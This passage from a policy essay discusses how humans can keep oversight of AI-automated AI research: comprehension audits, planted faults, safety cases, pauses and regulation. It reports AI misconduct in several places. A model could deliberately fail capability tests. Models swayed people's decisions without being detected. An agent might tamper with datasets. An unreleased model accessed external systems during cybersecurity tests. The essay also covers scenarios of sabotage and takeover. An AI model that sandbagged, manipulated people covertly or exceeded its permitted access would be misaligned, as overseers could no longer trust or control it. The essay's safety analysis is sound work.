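Companies may be reluctant to publish such figures because they can reveal research plans or embarrassing weaknesses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* therefore suggests that governments set up confidential reporting for some of the figures, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry.

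Bodkin and colleagues object that none of these metrics has a threshold for when automation has gone too far. They cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Respondents doubted that anyone could define effective limits for it, and one said that the more concrete a limit becomes, the less it has to do with the danger.

A company could promise to stop expanding automation if its reviewers caught fewer than, say, 70 per cent of planted faults. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would be harder to ignore than a worrying trend that nobody had promised to act on.

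### Making staff show that they understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose a limit based on what people understand. In a comprehension audit, the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research have to explain it to independent experts:

1. The auditors choose a contribution, such as a new training method or a completed experiment. They study it without telling the people responsible.
2. They then announce a meeting, soon enough that the team has no time to learn what it should already know.
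3. The team explains what the work does, why it took this form and how it can fail. Team members may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions.
4. The auditors pass the work, pass it on condition that the team fixes certain gaps, or fail it.

A contribution may consist of hundreds of agent runs, and whoever directed the runs and accepted their results is responsible for all of it. At least one person on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but nobody has to know everything. The auditors expect a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the research process, and good familiarity with the results. They don't expect anyone to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, since the whole field has trouble explaining this.

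If a team fails, the company must pause all releases, including internal ones, of every system that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the team loses its permission to release anything and the company withdraws the affected releases. But a failure doesn't count against anyone in a performance review. The team can appeal, though the pause stays in force during the appeal.

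This would demand much more than companies now ask of their staff. When Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" a piece of work, its definition requires a person to supervise and approve the result, but not to understand it.

The audits themselves need not take much staff time. Suppose each one occupies two auditors for a week, followed by a 90-minute meeting with four members of the team. Seventeen audits a quarter, a number that Bodkin and colleagues consider modest, would keep about three auditors busy full-time, and team members would spend a combined 102 hours in meetings.

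Preparing to pass the audits would take far more time. If a researcher's agents produce ten substantial changes a week and each takes her four hours to understand, she would need 40 hours a week just to keep up. She would have to let her agents do less or accept that she might fail an audit. If many researchers were in this position, the audits would limit the whole laboratory to the speed at which people can understand its work. The proposal is intended to impose this limit, but a developer racing its competitors might reject it for that reason.

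Comprehension audits are untested, so nobody knows how often teams would fail them or how well auditors could tell real understanding from rehearsed answers. Auditors need the expertise of senior researchers, who are scarce. Seventeen random audits would very probably reveal a problem that affects a quarter of all contributions, but would have only a 58 per cent chance of revealing one that affects a twentieth.

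People can also understand a piece of work and still miss what is wrong with it. A team might explain an experiment well without noticing that an agent had tampered with one of the datasets. Comprehension audits would therefore work better alongside planted faults than instead of them.

Outside auditors need to spend months inside a company to learn how it works. According to Bodkin and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to embedding auditors with meaningful access. A company could also have its own staff run the audits, but they would be judging their colleagues' work, which the company wants to release.

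### Requiring an argument before work continues

Understanding how a new model came about doesn't show that it is safe to use. A developer could therefore require a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

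If a developer needs a safety case before proceeding, missing evidence is a reason to wait. Without that requirement, the developer may continue until somebody finds a danger. The same rule could apply before a developer continues a training run or lets a new model do AI research.

How much protection this gives depends on the quality of the argument. Google DeepMind has published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which argues that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. The argument has two parts:

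1. To cause severe harm, the model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people, and to have at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. The model did too poorly on tests of these abilities to have what it would need.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument and finds that its first part depends heavily on human oversight. Google DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company or taking it over, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do either. The reviewers looked for the threat analysis and examples meant to support this premise but found only a short paragraph. They describe the premise as "asserted, not demonstrated".

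They also give examples of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both were accidents, so they don't show how often a saboteur would succeed. But in both cases one harmful change got past the ordinary controls, and a model with permission to make such changes might also need only one to cause severe harm.

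The safety case doesn't specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could step in, or how they would stop it. Barrett and colleagues add that AI systems can act faster than employees, produce more than people can read, and repeat one fault across many copies. In Google DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions without being detected in 35 to 56 per cent of cases.

The second part of the argument has gaps too. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests examined essentially the same thing, whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file. A model could also fail such a test on purpose. Barrett and colleagues think the results are moderate evidence that the model lacks the particular abilities tested, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities that matter in real use.

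Better tests alone would not close this gap. Engineers who build systems that could cause severe harm often have to show that the probability of failure is around one in a billion. To be 95 per cent confident of that from testing alone, a developer would need about three billion independent tests without a failure. A convincing safety case therefore needs other evidence, such as how the developer built the system and how staff oversee it.

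Despite these criticisms, Barrett and colleagues praise Google DeepMind for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly, and say that the gaps reflect the state of the field. The exercise was still useful because publishing the argument let outsiders identify exactly which premise about oversight needs evidence. Measuring how often planted sabotage is detected would be a good start. However, Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in any decision or had meant it only as research.

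The review took six people about one day a week for three months, and covered one round of comments without a reply from the developer. Working full-time, they might have finished in about 13 working days. A safety case can also expire, because it relies on the AI system lacking certain abilities, and developers are deliberately improving some of them. Barrett and colleagues want each safety case to state what would make it invalid.

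### How much would slowing down help?

A delay of thirteen working days is short at today's pace of AI development, but it may not be if development speeds up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens if AI systems take over all AI research and development. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

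The pace of progress after full automation depends largely on the return to research effort, which measures how strongly progress responds to extra research. Progress would accelerate if the return were above 1 and fade if it were below. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the return stayed in that range and nothing else held up the work, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A review lasting thirteen working days would then span as much progress as a six-month review does now.

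The paper says that this calculation rests on limited data and simplified models. Shortages of computing power or data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that take months could prevent such an acceleration. The paper also says that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion, although those from newer systems are probably getting close. It argues that governments should prepare in advance, because ordinary lawmaking would be far too slow once the acceleration had begun.

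The options they list include a limit on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and a requirement for adequate monitoring before research continues. Governments could also work with data centres on ways to pause particular AI research workloads. Bodkin and colleagues describe two further proposals by Lifland and colleagues. One would cap the computing power that developers use to make models more capable. The other would make developers wait before using a new model for AI research, giving people time to find its faults before it helps build its successor.

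In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes checkpoints based on what models can do and calls on companies and countries to coordinate the pace of progress. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that AI was becoming harder for people to understand and control. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that he expects laboratories to slow down voluntarily.

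A pause and a slower pace have different effects on oversight. Suppose AI output doubles every four months, while the capacity to review it doubles every year. A three-month pause lets that capacity grow by

2^(3/12) ≈ 1.19,

or 19 per cent, while output stands still. Once work resumes, the share of output that people can review falls by about 11 per cent a month, so the gain is gone after six weeks. If output instead doubled only once a year, the share would stay the same indefinitely.

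A short pause can still have lasting benefits if people use it to fix problems. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions. It restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause.

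The episode shows that a leading developer will interrupt important work after a serious incident. It is weaker evidence that developers would stop because their staff no longer understood the research, since losing that understanding produces no single alarming event. The repairs eWeek describes concerned containment, which makes some oversight failures less dangerous but doesn't help people judge the work. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to continue.

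### Can one developer slow down alone?

The larger a developer's lead, the longer it can slow down on its own before a rival catches up. Suppose a company is four months ahead of its nearest rival and starts working at half speed. The rival catches up after eight months. In that time the leader makes four months' worth of progress, so its staff have twice as long to check each step.

Few companies may have that much time. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available models were about four months behind the best closed ones, and competing closed models may well be closer behind. Once a company loses its lead, it is back in a race where skipping review can benefit it whatever its rival does.

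A unilateral slowdown by the leading company is most useful when its own model is the main danger, for instance just after it discovers that its agents have attacked outsiders. If the danger comes from the whole industry moving too fast, companies need an agreement to slow down, and each needs to know that the others are keeping to it. Chan, Winter and colleagues therefore recommend developing tools to verify compliance before anyone signs such an agreement.

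In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, Mark Brakel (2026) responds to a joint statement by heads of state and calls for pressure on the companies now. Brakel is the policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI.

### The case against slowing

Delay has victims too. Chan, Winter and colleagues expect that faster AI progress could bring forward medical cures and other benefits by years or decades. Suppose AI would discover treatments that save two million lives a year. A six-month delay would then cost a million lives. If a disaster caused by poorly overseen AI would kill a billion people, the delay would save more lives than it cost, on average, only if it made the disaster less likely by more than

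1 million / 1 billion = 0.1

percentage points.

A delay doesn't make anyone safer by itself. If people spend the six months much as they would have spent any other six months, the delay only postpones the disaster, and the million lives are lost for nothing. Someone who favours slowing down should therefore be able to say what people would do with the time, such as train more reviewers or test a method of oversight that doesn't yet work.

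A general slowdown could also hold back safety research, which AI might otherwise speed up. Developers could reduce this effect by limiting only work that makes models more capable, though much research improves both capability and safety.

Another objection, raised by Chan, Winter and colleagues, is that a government with badly designed powers to slow AI development could slow down every company except the one it favours. Rules that apply equally to all developers above a certain level of capability would make this harder.

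The US government has mainly been concerned with winning the AI race. The Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump has made beating China a top economic and security priority and has dismissed the need for international guardrails. If a rival would ignore any limits, slowing down at home could give it the lead without making the world safer. This objection to slowing down is strongest while nobody can verify compliance with an agreement. It is much weaker against measures that take little time, such as planting faults or making teams explain their work.

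### Would a law test ability or only presence?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which starts to apply in December 2027, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, mainly through design. A company must build the system so that overseers can understand its capabilities and limits. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the law doesn't clearly specify how much they must understand. A company might therefore comply by providing clear displays, good instructions and a working stop button, without measuring how many errors the overseers catch.

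This is still better than requiring only a signature, because an overseer with poor information or no means of stopping the system has little chance of overseeing it well. But Article 14 does more to guarantee the conditions for oversight than the result. It also has little bearing on AI research inside a laboratory, because the Act's high-risk categories include uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not the development of new AI models.

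Many other rules apply only once a company releases a model to the public. Bodkin and colleagues note that recent serious incidents involved models that companies were still using only internally. Chan, Winter and colleagues write that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which figures companies must report. They cite laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

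One proposal would require companies to tell governments and outside auditors how they decide to give AI systems more research work, how people oversee those systems and what incidents have occurred. Independent evaluators could also test a model before the company uses it internally, or work inside the company, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. An inspector on site could deliberately introduce faults or question a research team without warning. An inspector who only read reports might learn little more than that someone had approved the work.

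In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says that OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements based on what AI systems can do. Such a law would determine which systems need safeguards, but it would still have to specify how a company proves that its staff can oversee them.

The details would matter even if countries agreed on strong principles. A 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between experts, says that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval means nothing if the person giving it doesn't understand the work. A laboratory could comply with the statement's wording by having someone click "approve" before each new training run.

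The British government is trying to negotiate an international agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI systems were approaching the point where they could build themselves without human control. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes his core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

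Burnham relied on a letter from AISI, which believes, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. AISI also wrote that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

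Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at their summit in November 2027. His principles include human control, transparency and independent verification of how companies develop AI. Verification under the compact could test whether oversight works, but only if the verifiers have the expertise and access to check what overseers catch. They would also need money. The Associated Press puts the budget of the American counterpart to Britain's AISI at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's.

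Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the summit to act. By February 2026, AISI had found that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI can complete by itself was doubling in less than five months. At that rate, the length would grow more than fivefold in the year before the leaders meet.
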